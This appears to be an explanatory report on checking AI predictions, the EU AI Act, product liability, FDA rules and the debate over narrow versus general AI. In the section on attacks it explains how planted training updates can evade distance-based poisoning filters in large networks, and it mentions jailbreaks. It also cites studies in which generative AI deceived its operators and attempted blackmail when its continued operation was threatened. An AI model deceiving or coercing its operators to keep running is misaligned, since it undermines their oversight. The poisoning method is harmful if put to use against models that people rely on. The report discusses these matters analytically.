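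A proof in Lean could also be misleading if its author added an unproved assumption or if it exploited a bug in the kernel. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for both. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems use. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the results came from the checking programs, and anyone can repeat the checks with the scripts he published.

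The certificate does not explain why the hypothesis is true. With the help of AI models, Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide to the proof, but it relies on 13 numbered assumptions that it does not prove. Alessandro Masullo's more traditional attempt, a 940-page draft proof written without Lean, appeared in the same week. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mathematicians then have to judge for themselves whether each reported problem is real and whether the author can repair it.

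### Why proteins and weather have no instant checker

A program can check a proof against rules that people have written down in full. To check a forecast or a predicted molecular structure, it needs a measurement of the actual weather or molecule. For a forecast of tomorrow's wind, that measurement is available in a day, but for a protein it can take months of laboratory work.

Software can still reject some impossible answers, such as negative rainfall or overlapping atoms, but a wrong answer can pass these tests. Strict tests can also reject correct answers. In the carbonic anhydrase case, a filter that allowed no overlaps would have rejected the correct pose and kept the wrong one.

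Repeated attempts are also much less useful with an imperfect checker. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 drug designs, of which 100 work, and a checker accepts every working design and 1% of the others. It accepts 100 that work and 99 that don't, so a chemist who makes one of the accepted designs has about an even chance of success. Generating another 10,000 designs would not improve those odds. A second forecasting model only adds another prediction and may share the first model's errors, as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather often did on record-breaking weather, so it isn't a substitute for a checker.

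Programs can, however, immediately check parts of an agent's work, such as whether its code runs, whether it converted the units correctly, and whether the wind speed in its report matches the weather model's raw output. These checks would catch many reading errors, but they would not have caught the mistake about Alaska. With GPT-5.2, Zephyrus hit programming errors on up to 7.6% of questions and fixed all of them, but the code that missed the American storm ran without an error message.

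## Who is responsible in law when a prediction is wrong

Safety law mostly regulates an AI system according to its intended purpose, the use that its maker declares. A company that sells software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis must show that the software does this safely. A company that sells a general-purpose chat model may declare no particular use, so regulators have no obvious task on which to require accuracy. If a wrong prediction injures someone, liability law determines who pays. It is largely separate from safety law, but a breach of safety rules can help the injured person win in court.

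### Duties that depend on a purpose

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and offers it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, an organisation such as a hospital that uses the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and includes the conditions of use.

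This works well for a narrow system. If a sepsis tool's instructions limit it to adults in emergency departments, the provider knows which patients to include in its tests, and a hospital that uses the tool on newborns knows that it is going outside the instructions.

A chat model has no such limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be harder to determine. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising promoted them.

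The guidelines are not binding, and only courts can settle what the Act means. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. If the final version keeps the strict passage, a company that advertises a chatbot as a helper for doctors could not avoid the high-risk rules by adding a disclaimer.

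AI can count as a safety component even if its declared purpose is not safety. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

### The AI Act's two tracks

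A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Its use may be on a list that includes hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Or it may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. EU device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate enough for its intended purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must also log events automatically. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

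The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), they must document their models for companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

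None of these duties requires the provider to show that the model can diagnose sepsis or forecast rain. The accuracy requirement applies instead to the finished high-risk system, once somebody has given it a purpose. The Act's preamble justifies the separate rules for these models on the grounds that many other companies build products on them and need to understand them.

The two tracks also have different timetables. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

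| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

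Existing medical device law applies to a dedicated sepsis tool both before and after the new duties begin in 2028. Some tools may never have to meet those duties, because a provider that lawfully sold the first unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This saves makers the cost of a new assessment, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

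### The exclusion for scientific research

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to their output (activeMind.legal). This exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research (*Recital 25*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

A protein model that scientists use only for research can qualify for the Act's research exemption, but a chat model used for the same research cannot, because its provider also offers it for other purposes. Under the preamble, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act. A biologist who asks a chatbot about an enzyme does not take on the duties that apply to high-risk uses, since ordinary laboratory research is not one of those uses. The chatbot's provider keeps the duties it already had.

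The exclusion would not cover a hospital that used a research model to choose a patient's treatment, or the weather model AIFS, which ECMWF runs to produce public forecasts. But weather models like AIFS do not normally count as general-purpose, and ordinary weather forecasting is not on the high-risk list. The general-purpose and high-risk rules therefore impose few or no duties for many of the specialised systems that scientists and forecasters rely on. The accuracy of these systems depends on scoring that forecasters and scientists organise themselves.

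### Giving a general model a medical purpose

If a company takes a general chat system that is not high-risk and sells it to hospitals as a sepsis predictor, it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the company then becomes the system's provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer responsible under the Act for that version of the system.

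The original provider normally still has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, it must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and give access for testing. The European Parliament and Council also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a clause could be responsible for proving the accuracy of a model it cannot inspect.

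It is less clear whether a hospital becomes a provider when one of its doctors asks a chatbot about a patient. A hospital that tells all its staff to assess sepsis risk with the chatbot has arguably given the chatbot a new purpose. One doctor's question looks more like misuse of a product whose purpose has not changed. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on this article.

The provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. If a medical company uses 10²¹ operations to fine-tune a model that took 10²⁵ to train, it uses one ten-thousandth of the original computation and does not become the model's provider. But if it sells the result for predicting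 sepsis, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

### Whether the Act is harder on specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised models more than models that claim general abilities. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye, and blame lobbying by large AI companies.

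The complaint is fair where a specialist tool competes with a chatbot that officially has no medical purpose. The tool's maker has to prove that it is accurate, while the chatbot company does not, even if doctors use the chatbot for the same job. Clearly excluding medical use in the chatbot's documents may keep it out of the high-risk class, even though people can still ask it medical questions.

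The doctor analogy is less convincing when both companies openly offer the same service, because the same high-risk duties then apply to both. Providers of general-purpose models also have duties that the providers of AlphaFold and FourCastNet do not, and those duties took effect three years before the Act's requirements for medical devices will apply. The research exclusion also favours specialised systems.

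The EU's purpose-based rules for AI come from older product safety law, where the same motor can go into a fan or a lift and only the lift needs strict checks. The European Commission proposed rules of this kind for AI in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the separate duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Lobbying also played some part. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

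The regulators' stated reason is proportionality. The European Commission says the high-risk class for products should cover only AI that affects their safety, and should spare low-risk products unnecessary burdens. This is a good reason not to make every chatbot pass a sepsis test. It is a weaker reason for demanding no such test when a provider knows that many hospitals use its chatbot to assess patients. The Commission's strict reading of "intended purpose" would narrow this gap, but only for companies whose own publicity invites such use. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues also have a wider case for specialisation, which does not depend on the AI Act.)

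### Product liability in the European Union

Injured patients can seek compensation under EU product liability law, but not under the AI Act. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older products. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was not careless.

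The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computer or over the internet. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a patient may have a claim against both the company that sold a sepsis tool and the company that made the language model inside it. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

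A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. This is difficult with a neural network, because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The directive therefore helps in several ways:

- If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
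- If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. If the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer usually can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. A company that updates a hosted model without telling users therefore stays responsible for the new version.

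For chatbots in particular, it is uncertain whether the rules cover wrong answers, because the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong medical answer is also bad advice rather than a defective product.

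The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper prints the same text for everyone, while a chatbot calculates an answer from a patient's details using software that is clearly a product. A faulty sepsis tool harms patients only through the information it gives, so a rule that excluded all wrong information would remove most of the directive's protection for medical software. But the court has not yet ruled on an AI system's answer under the new directive.

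### Medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A chatbot sold as a general assistant, with no medical claims, therefore generally falls outside its rules, even though it can answer medical questions. But JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that even lower-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labels, claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use.

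Under a law Congress passed in 2016, some software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out the conditions. The software must display or analyse medical information, but must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one independently. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers is generally a medical device, as CITI Program points out.

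The independent review condition is a problem for language models. A doctor can check a formula that adds points for fever and a fast pulse, but a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its estimate. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises companies that use language models in decision-support products to pay attention to how accessible the training data are, but leading developers disclose little about their training data.

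The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. The agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that the agency did not ask for public comment. The next day, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Makers of devices that need FDA review must still supply evidence, but they have less official advice on what to provide.

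A sepsis alert would probably not qualify for the exemption, because doctors have little time to review it. The 2022 version of the guidance listed software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example of a device. In 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool for sepsis, as a medical device.

Makers of AI medical devices can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, under a power Congress gave the agency in 2022. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis tool might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The plan could require the new version to catch at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, on records from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the new version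 passes, the maker can release it without another application. Otherwise the maker has to keep the old version or apply again. Similarly, under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the first one.

Such a plan suits a company that controls its own model. A device that sends patients' details to another company's hosted chat model could change at any time without its maker's knowledge. The maker would need a contract that fixes the model version, or at least allows time to test each new one.

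### What governments test before release

Governments also test some general-purpose models before release, but mainly to find out whether they could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to new models. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

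An early example was a joint test with the UK's AI Safety Institute of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. It covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and how easily users could get round the model's safeguards. The biology part included research questions with known answers, so the institutes measured some scientific accuracy, but they did so to judge whether the model's knowledge could be misused. They would therefore treat a high score as a warning, even though a hospital would want a high score.

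The EU's rules for models with systemic risk have a similar focus. The code of practice the Commission offers providers lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model can pass checks for all four without anyone measuring how well it estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

### A hospital acts on a wrong risk estimate

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department in 2029, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to new medical devices. A dedicated medical device estimates her risk of sepsis at 4%, and the doctor sends her to an ordinary ward without antibiotics. She does have sepsis, and she loses a leg because treatment was delayed. In a second version, the doctor types her test results into a general chatbot, which also gives a risk of 4%. The table is based on the assumption that the laws have not changed and that the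 chatbot company neither advertises nor permits medical use.

| | Who must have tested what | Who holds the records | Whom the patient can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, dedicated device | The maker must have tested its accuracy for the declared use, with an outside assessment | The maker has the test results, and the hospital has its logs and her medical record | The maker, and the hospital under national law |
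| EU, general chatbot | Nobody for this task, unless the hospital became the provider | The chatbot company may have the conversation, and the hospital has whatever the doctor saved | The hospital, and the chatbot company with more difficulty |
| US, dedicated device | The maker must have shown the FDA that it was safe and effective, or equivalent to an existing device | The maker and the FDA have the application, and the hospital has her medical record | The doctor and hospital for malpractice, and usually the maker |
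| US, general chatbot | Nobody for this task | The chatbot company may have the conversation, and the hospital has whatever the doctor saved | The doctor and hospital for malpractice, and the chatbot company on uncertain grounds |

The patient's lawyer first has to show that the estimate was wrong in a legal sense. If a well-calibrated device gives 1,000 patients a 4% risk of sepsis, about 40 of them will have it, and this patient could be one of them. If 120 of the 1,000 had sepsis, the device's estimate was only a third of the true risk for patients like her, which would be much better evidence of a defect.

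With the dedicated device, the lawyer can look for evidence in the maker's test results and compare them with the accuracy stated in the instructions. In the EU, a maker that refuses to disclose these results risks having a court presume the device defective. In the US, the lawyer can demand them before trial. The hospital's own results matter too, because accuracy can vary greatly between hospitals, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. A maker could have tested its device properly elsewhere, and the hospital could have ignored a year of missed cases.

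The chatbot company may have no such results to disclose. The EU's presumption applies when a company withholds evidence, but not when it lacks evidence that it had no duty to collect. The woman's claim against the company would be much stronger if a court decided that the chatbot's marketing had made it a high-risk system. The company would then have broken mandatory safety rules by selling it without the required tests, and the court could presume a defect on that ground.

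Her claim against the hospital is probably easier if the doctor relied on a general chatbot against its terms. That is much harder to defend than following an approved device within its instructions, which a doctor can say was reasonable practice. The software's estimate does not excuse the doctor from examining the patient in either case, and a high fever with falling blood pressure should have raised suspicion whatever the estimate was.

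In the United States, the medical devices reviewed most thoroughly can be the hardest to sue over. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Most devices go through a lighter review based on similarity to an existing product, and the court ruled in 1996 that this review does not generally block such claims.

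American courts are still deciding whether product liability applies to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product insofar as the alleged defects were in the app's design rather than in the ideas and expressions in its conversations. A wrong risk estimate is hard to classify under this distinction because it is part of a conversation but results from how the system works.

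Chatbot companies also try to limit their liability by contract. Under OpenAI's terms of December 2024, individual users outside Europe were not to treat its output as a sole source of truth or use it for medical decisions about a person. The terms capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. The woman never agreed to these terms, so they do not automatically bind her, and the EU directive does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to an injured person. But if the hospital pays her compensation and tries to recover the money from the chatbot company, it may get almost nothing back because of the cap.

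The evidence may also be gone before an injured patient sues. In the EU, she has three years to begin a product liability claim once she knows about the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires the hospital to keep the device's logs for only six months unless another law says otherwise. A chatbot company may delete the conversation sooner and retire the model that produced the answers. A hospital that saves the model's version, the exact question and the full answer in the patient's record would at least preserve what the doctor saw.

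## Arguments for and against building narrow systems

Safety law mostly depends on a system's declared purpose. Some researchers think engineering should too, and want developers to build each system for one defined job. Others expect general models to overtake specialised ones because they learn from more kinds of data and make better use of growing computing power.

### Specifying and testing a task

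In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They oppose the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost anything a person can. According to Jaiswal (2025), they argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system whose uses are undefined. Someone testing a sepsis alert can collect patient records and count the missed cases, but someone testing a system meant to do everything does not know which cases to collect. Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, but the point about testing does not depend on that history.

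Hanna and Bender repeated the objection in a podcast recorded in December 2025, after a group of researchers proposed a new definition of AGI. Such a definition might help people agree on whether a system counts as AGI, but a hospital would still need to find out which uses of the system were safe.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want each component of a system to have a specification, a precise statement of what it does well and what it cannot do safely. Their example is SHA-256, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers could study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex modern software now relies on it. Engineers can even prove before release that some ordinary programs meet their specifications, but neural networks are poorly suited to such proofs.

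Even a narrow task can be hard to specify. Nobody can write down everything that makes a translation good, for example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that some specifications might run to more than a million lines of code, and that people disagree about the right answer on other tasks, such as moderating social media. For tasks where people disagree, they suggest specifying who decides and by what procedure, much as a constitution sets out how a country changes its laws. They also warn against overspecialisation, since a tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working when the setting changes. ECMWF's AI weather model had this problem when the weather maps it starts from improved.

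An organisation with the time and skill can largely answer Gebru and Torres's objection by testing a general model on one narrow job, but this does not help the many people who use these models without testing them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that products like ChatGPT spread quickly partly because people can use them without reading any documentation, which also makes it easier to use them for unsuitable jobs.

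### Attacks and permissions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that general models are easier to attack. One method is poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. General models learn from huge and varied collections of web pages, where a malicious page is hard to spot.

Poisoning is harder to stop in larger networks. Each training example produces an update, which is a small change to every weight in the network, and the usual defence discards updates that are unusually far from the average. Suppose updates from clean examples vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. In a network with one weight, a typical clean update is about 1 away from the average. With 10,000 weights, the deviations add up to a distance of about √10,000 = 100. An attacker can then plant updates that are 100 away from the average, all in the same direction,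 and a filter based only on distance will let them through. If 1% of the updates are planted, they shift the average by about 1, compared with 0.01 in the network with one weight.

Large models have other weaknesses. The leading method of protecting private training data disturbs large models more than small ones because it adds noise to every weight. Models that accept long inputs give users more room for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

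Most of this is an argument against large models trained on unvetted data, whether general or specialised. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count recommendation engines as specialised, but say fake accounts have used them to influence what billions of people see. A forecasting bot built on a general language model also inherits that model's weaknesses, even though it does only one job.

Their advice on permissions applies to systems of any size. Engineers should give each component only the access it needs, to limit the damage from a fault or an attack. A protein model, for example, does not need an internet connection or a webcam. Limiting access is easier when a component has one defined job. It does not give complete protection, because other software may act on the component's output. If a program sends a language model's text directly as email, an attacker can use the model to spread malicious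 messages even though the model only writes text.

### What a narrow system cannot do

In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators, attempted blackmail when its continued operation was threatened, and responded in a way that could have led to a murder. He argues that AlphaFold and Waymo's self-driving systems will not misbehave in these ways because they operate within much narrower limits.

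Limiting a system to a narrow task rules out some kinds of harm but does not make the others rare. AlphaFold cannot threaten anyone, because it produces only structures and confidence scores. Waymo's software cannot write a blackmail letter either, but it controls a heavy vehicle in traffic and could kill someone through an ordinary mistake. Epic's original sepsis model could only produce a risk score, and it still missed most sepsis cases.

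Developers can also limit what a general model does by withholding tools and permissions. A chat model without tools cannot delete files, but its answers can still mislead readers.

Marcus (2025) also claims in *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* that specialised tools are often more effective. The essay cites a study in which 95% of companies that had run AI pilots found little or no return. This suggests that many companies were disappointed with AI in 2025, but not that specialised tools would have done the same work better. In direct comparisons, which type of system does better depends on the task. Specialised networks predict protein structures far better than general-purpose systems do, but for forecasting one-off political events they have no large record of similar cases to learn from.

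### Predictable AI

An unreliable system is much less dangerous if its users know in advance when it will fail. In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (January 2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that developers should put this predictability ahead of better average performance. They imagine six self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One has trouble mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger can check the route or the weather before setting out. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so the same checks help much less.

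They measure unpredictability by how badly the best available predictor does at forecasting the system's successes and failures. One suitable measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. Suppose a car completes every journey on straight roads and fails on every winding one, and 62.5% of journeys are on straight roads. A passenger who knows the road can predict every result, for a score of 0. If another car fails at random on 37.5% of journeys, the best anyone can do is to forecast a 62.5% chance of success each time, which gives an average score of

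0.625 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.375 × 0.625² = 0.23.

The two cars have the same success rate, but a passenger can avoid every failure of the first by staying off winding roads.

The measure also depends on how complex a predictor is allowed to be. A pattern that only a large neural network can detect does not help a passenger without one. A system can also be perfectly predictable and still useless, for example if it sends every customer complaint to the wrong department.

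An operator could use the system only when its predicted chance of success is above a set threshold. Crystallographers do something similar when they cut the low-confidence parts out of an AlphaFold prediction. The threshold works only if the predictions of success are reliable.

Zhou and colleagues agree that general models have no specification to test against, because they have no single task. But a general model can be useful without working on every input, provided users can tell which inputs it handles well. At present they often cannot, as Claude Fable 5.2's uneven results on protein contacts showed. Specialised systems can have the same problem. DeepECtransformer, for example, scored a wrong prediction above a correct one.

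### Why a single score is not enough

Users need detailed test results to learn where a system fails, but developers often publish only an average. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same program would have scored higher if it had been tested only on light-skinned faces.

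An average can also hide differences between AI and human experts. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six found. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might have replaced its radiologists, even though using both would have caught more cancers.

Average scores are especially hard to interpret for general models, whose tests must cover many unrelated abilities. In the overall score of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, questions about sports count as much as questions about cause and effect. But the face classifier performed only one task, which shows that narrow systems need detailed results too.

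Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by the features that might affect them and publish the result for every test case, so that others can look for patterns. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Detailed reporting takes work because somebody has to label each case. Results for small groups of cases can also be misleading. If a model is right 80% of the time on every topic, and a test has ten questions on each of 20 topics, the model will probably score 60% or less on two or three topics by chance alone. A careless reader could mistake these for real weaknesses.

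### Stein's paradox

The arguments so far mostly favour narrow systems, but one argument for breadth comes from statistics. In the 1950s Charles Stein showed that someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can be more accurate overall by combining the data than by treating each separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss this result, known as Stein's paradox, as a possible theoretical basis for training AI on all kinds of data.

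Suppose the quantities are the weight of a parcel, the brightness of a star and the yield of a wheat field. There is one noisy measurement of each, in units that give the noise a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The James–Stein estimator instead multiplies all *k* measurements by the same factor:

1 − (*k* − 2) / (sum of the squared measurements).

If the measurements are 3, 1 and 2, the sum of their squares is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and the factor is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.929. The estimates become 2.79, 0.93 and 1.86. Whatever the true values are, this method has a lower total expected squared error than using the measurements unchanged.

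The James–Stein method works because noise tends to make the measurements, taken together, too far from zero. On average, the sum of their squares is larger than the sum of the squared true values by *k*, so shrinking them all slightly helps. The improvement can be small. Leaving the measurements unchanged gives an expected total error of 3, and for measurements like these the method reduces it to roughly 3 − 1/14 = 2.93. If all three true values were zero, the total would fall to 2.

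Shrinking the measurements can reduce the total error while making individual estimates worse. For example, if the true values are 3.2, 0.5 and 1.5, shrinking reduces the total squared error from 0.54 to 0.48 but raises the error for the first quantity from 0.04 to 0.17. A hospital that needs only a good estimate of sepsis risk doesn't benefit if only the other estimates improve.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the theorem ignores the amount of computation needed, and a general system may need much more. They note that scientists have organised themselves into specialised communities. The theorem also assumes that all the data are safe to use. When data are pooled, someone who corrupts one part can affect the rest. For instance, if an attacker changed the third measurement from 2 to 0, the factor would fall to 0.9 and the estimate of the first quantity would drop from 2.79 to 2.70. Pooling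 personal data can also make it easier to identify the people in the data.

A neural network is also very different from a James–Stein estimator, so the theorem does not show that a general model will beat a specialised one at any particular job. Specialised systems pool data too. AlphaFold learns from thousands of protein families together. This is a better choice than training a separate network for each family, but it is not a reason to add unrelated text to the training data.

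### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a historical argument for generality in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves overtook programs built around experts' understanding of the game.

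Some observers expect language models to replace scientific models like AlphaFold. The Institute for Progress argues that specialised models can lead to life-saving discoveries now, while it is unclear whether language models will catch up. It adds that the datasets used for specialised models will be useful either way, because developers can also train or fine-tune general models on them.

The point about datasets holds even if Sutton is right. Whether to build the specialised model as well depends partly on its cost. Training the weather model GenCast cost about $10,000, which would be worthwhile even if a general model overtook it within a year or two. The DNA model Evo2 is a bigger gamble, since its final training run would have cost about $10 million if NVIDIA had not provided the processors.

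Sutton's lesson is also about methods, and a general method can produce a specialised system. Search is a general method, but a chess program that wins by searching millions of moves still only plays chess. AlphaFold 3's developers adopted a more general method when they replaced a custom-built structure module with a diffusion module, but the output was still a molecular structure. So the lesson is better evidence that specialised systems will become simpler than that they will disappear.

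In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. He hopes for more generic ones that can make a wider range of predictions, such as about fluids and other complex physical systems. These would still be scientific models rather than chatbots. LeCun is sceptical of language models because he thinks people will always ask unusual questions that the models' training did not cover. He also chairs a company that is developing an alternative. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so they can go beyond the answers in their training data, at least where a program can check the result.

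LeCun also thinks that no system can be completely general. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that any learning system can learn only a small share of all possible tasks efficiently. But most of those tasks have no pattern that anyone would want to learn, so the theorems do not settle whether a future model could learn all the tasks people care about, including predicting protein structures and writing letters.

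### Fields with too little data

A dedicated model can only be built where there are enough data to train it. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, to which scientists had been adding protein structures since 1971. The Institute for Progress thinks that researchers have already built specialised models for most of the problems where doing so was easy. Data are harder to collect in other areas, because making a single new material can take years, large earthquakes are rare, and biologists are still developing ways to track many molecules at once inside a living cell.

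Simulations can supply some of the missing data, but a model trained on them may learn their mistakes. The Institute for Progress warns that even ERA5, the reanalysis used to train most AI weather models, may break physical conservation laws in places because its makers force a physics-based model to match observations. Models trained on simulations of materials have proposed many new materials, but materials scientists doubt that most of these can be made. Automated laboratories can produce real measurements faster, though mainly for well-defined experiments that vary a few conditions at a time.

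LeCun suggests training a generic model on plentiful data from many sources and then fine-tuning it on the small dataset from a particular experiment, if the inputs have a similar form. NOAA did something like this when it adapted GraphCast to its own weather analyses. But fine-tuning language models on scientific text often made their references worse.

### Misuse of narrow tools

Marcus's safety argument is about systems that act against their operators' wishes, but a narrow tool that does what its user wants can still be dangerous if the user wants to cause harm. The Institute for Progress warns that people could use scientific models to design harmful viruses or materials, because the abilities that help researchers can also help attackers.

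Misuse may be harder to detect in a narrow tool than in a chat model. A chat model's developer can look for signs of harmful intent in the conversation and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, although users sometimes get around these refusals. A biological design program may receive only technical inputs, which reveal little about the user's plans. Such programs have usually required expertise to run, but an AI agent that can operate them for a beginner weakens that barrier.

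The Institute for Progress suggests testing risky models for dangerous abilities, giving access in stages, checking who the users are and planning for incidents. These measures work best when the developer keeps control of the model, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But restricting access makes it harder for outside scientists to find a model's errors. The law may not require any of these precautions for a specialised tool. For example, the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover only the most powerful general-purpose models, so a biological design program can fall outside them.
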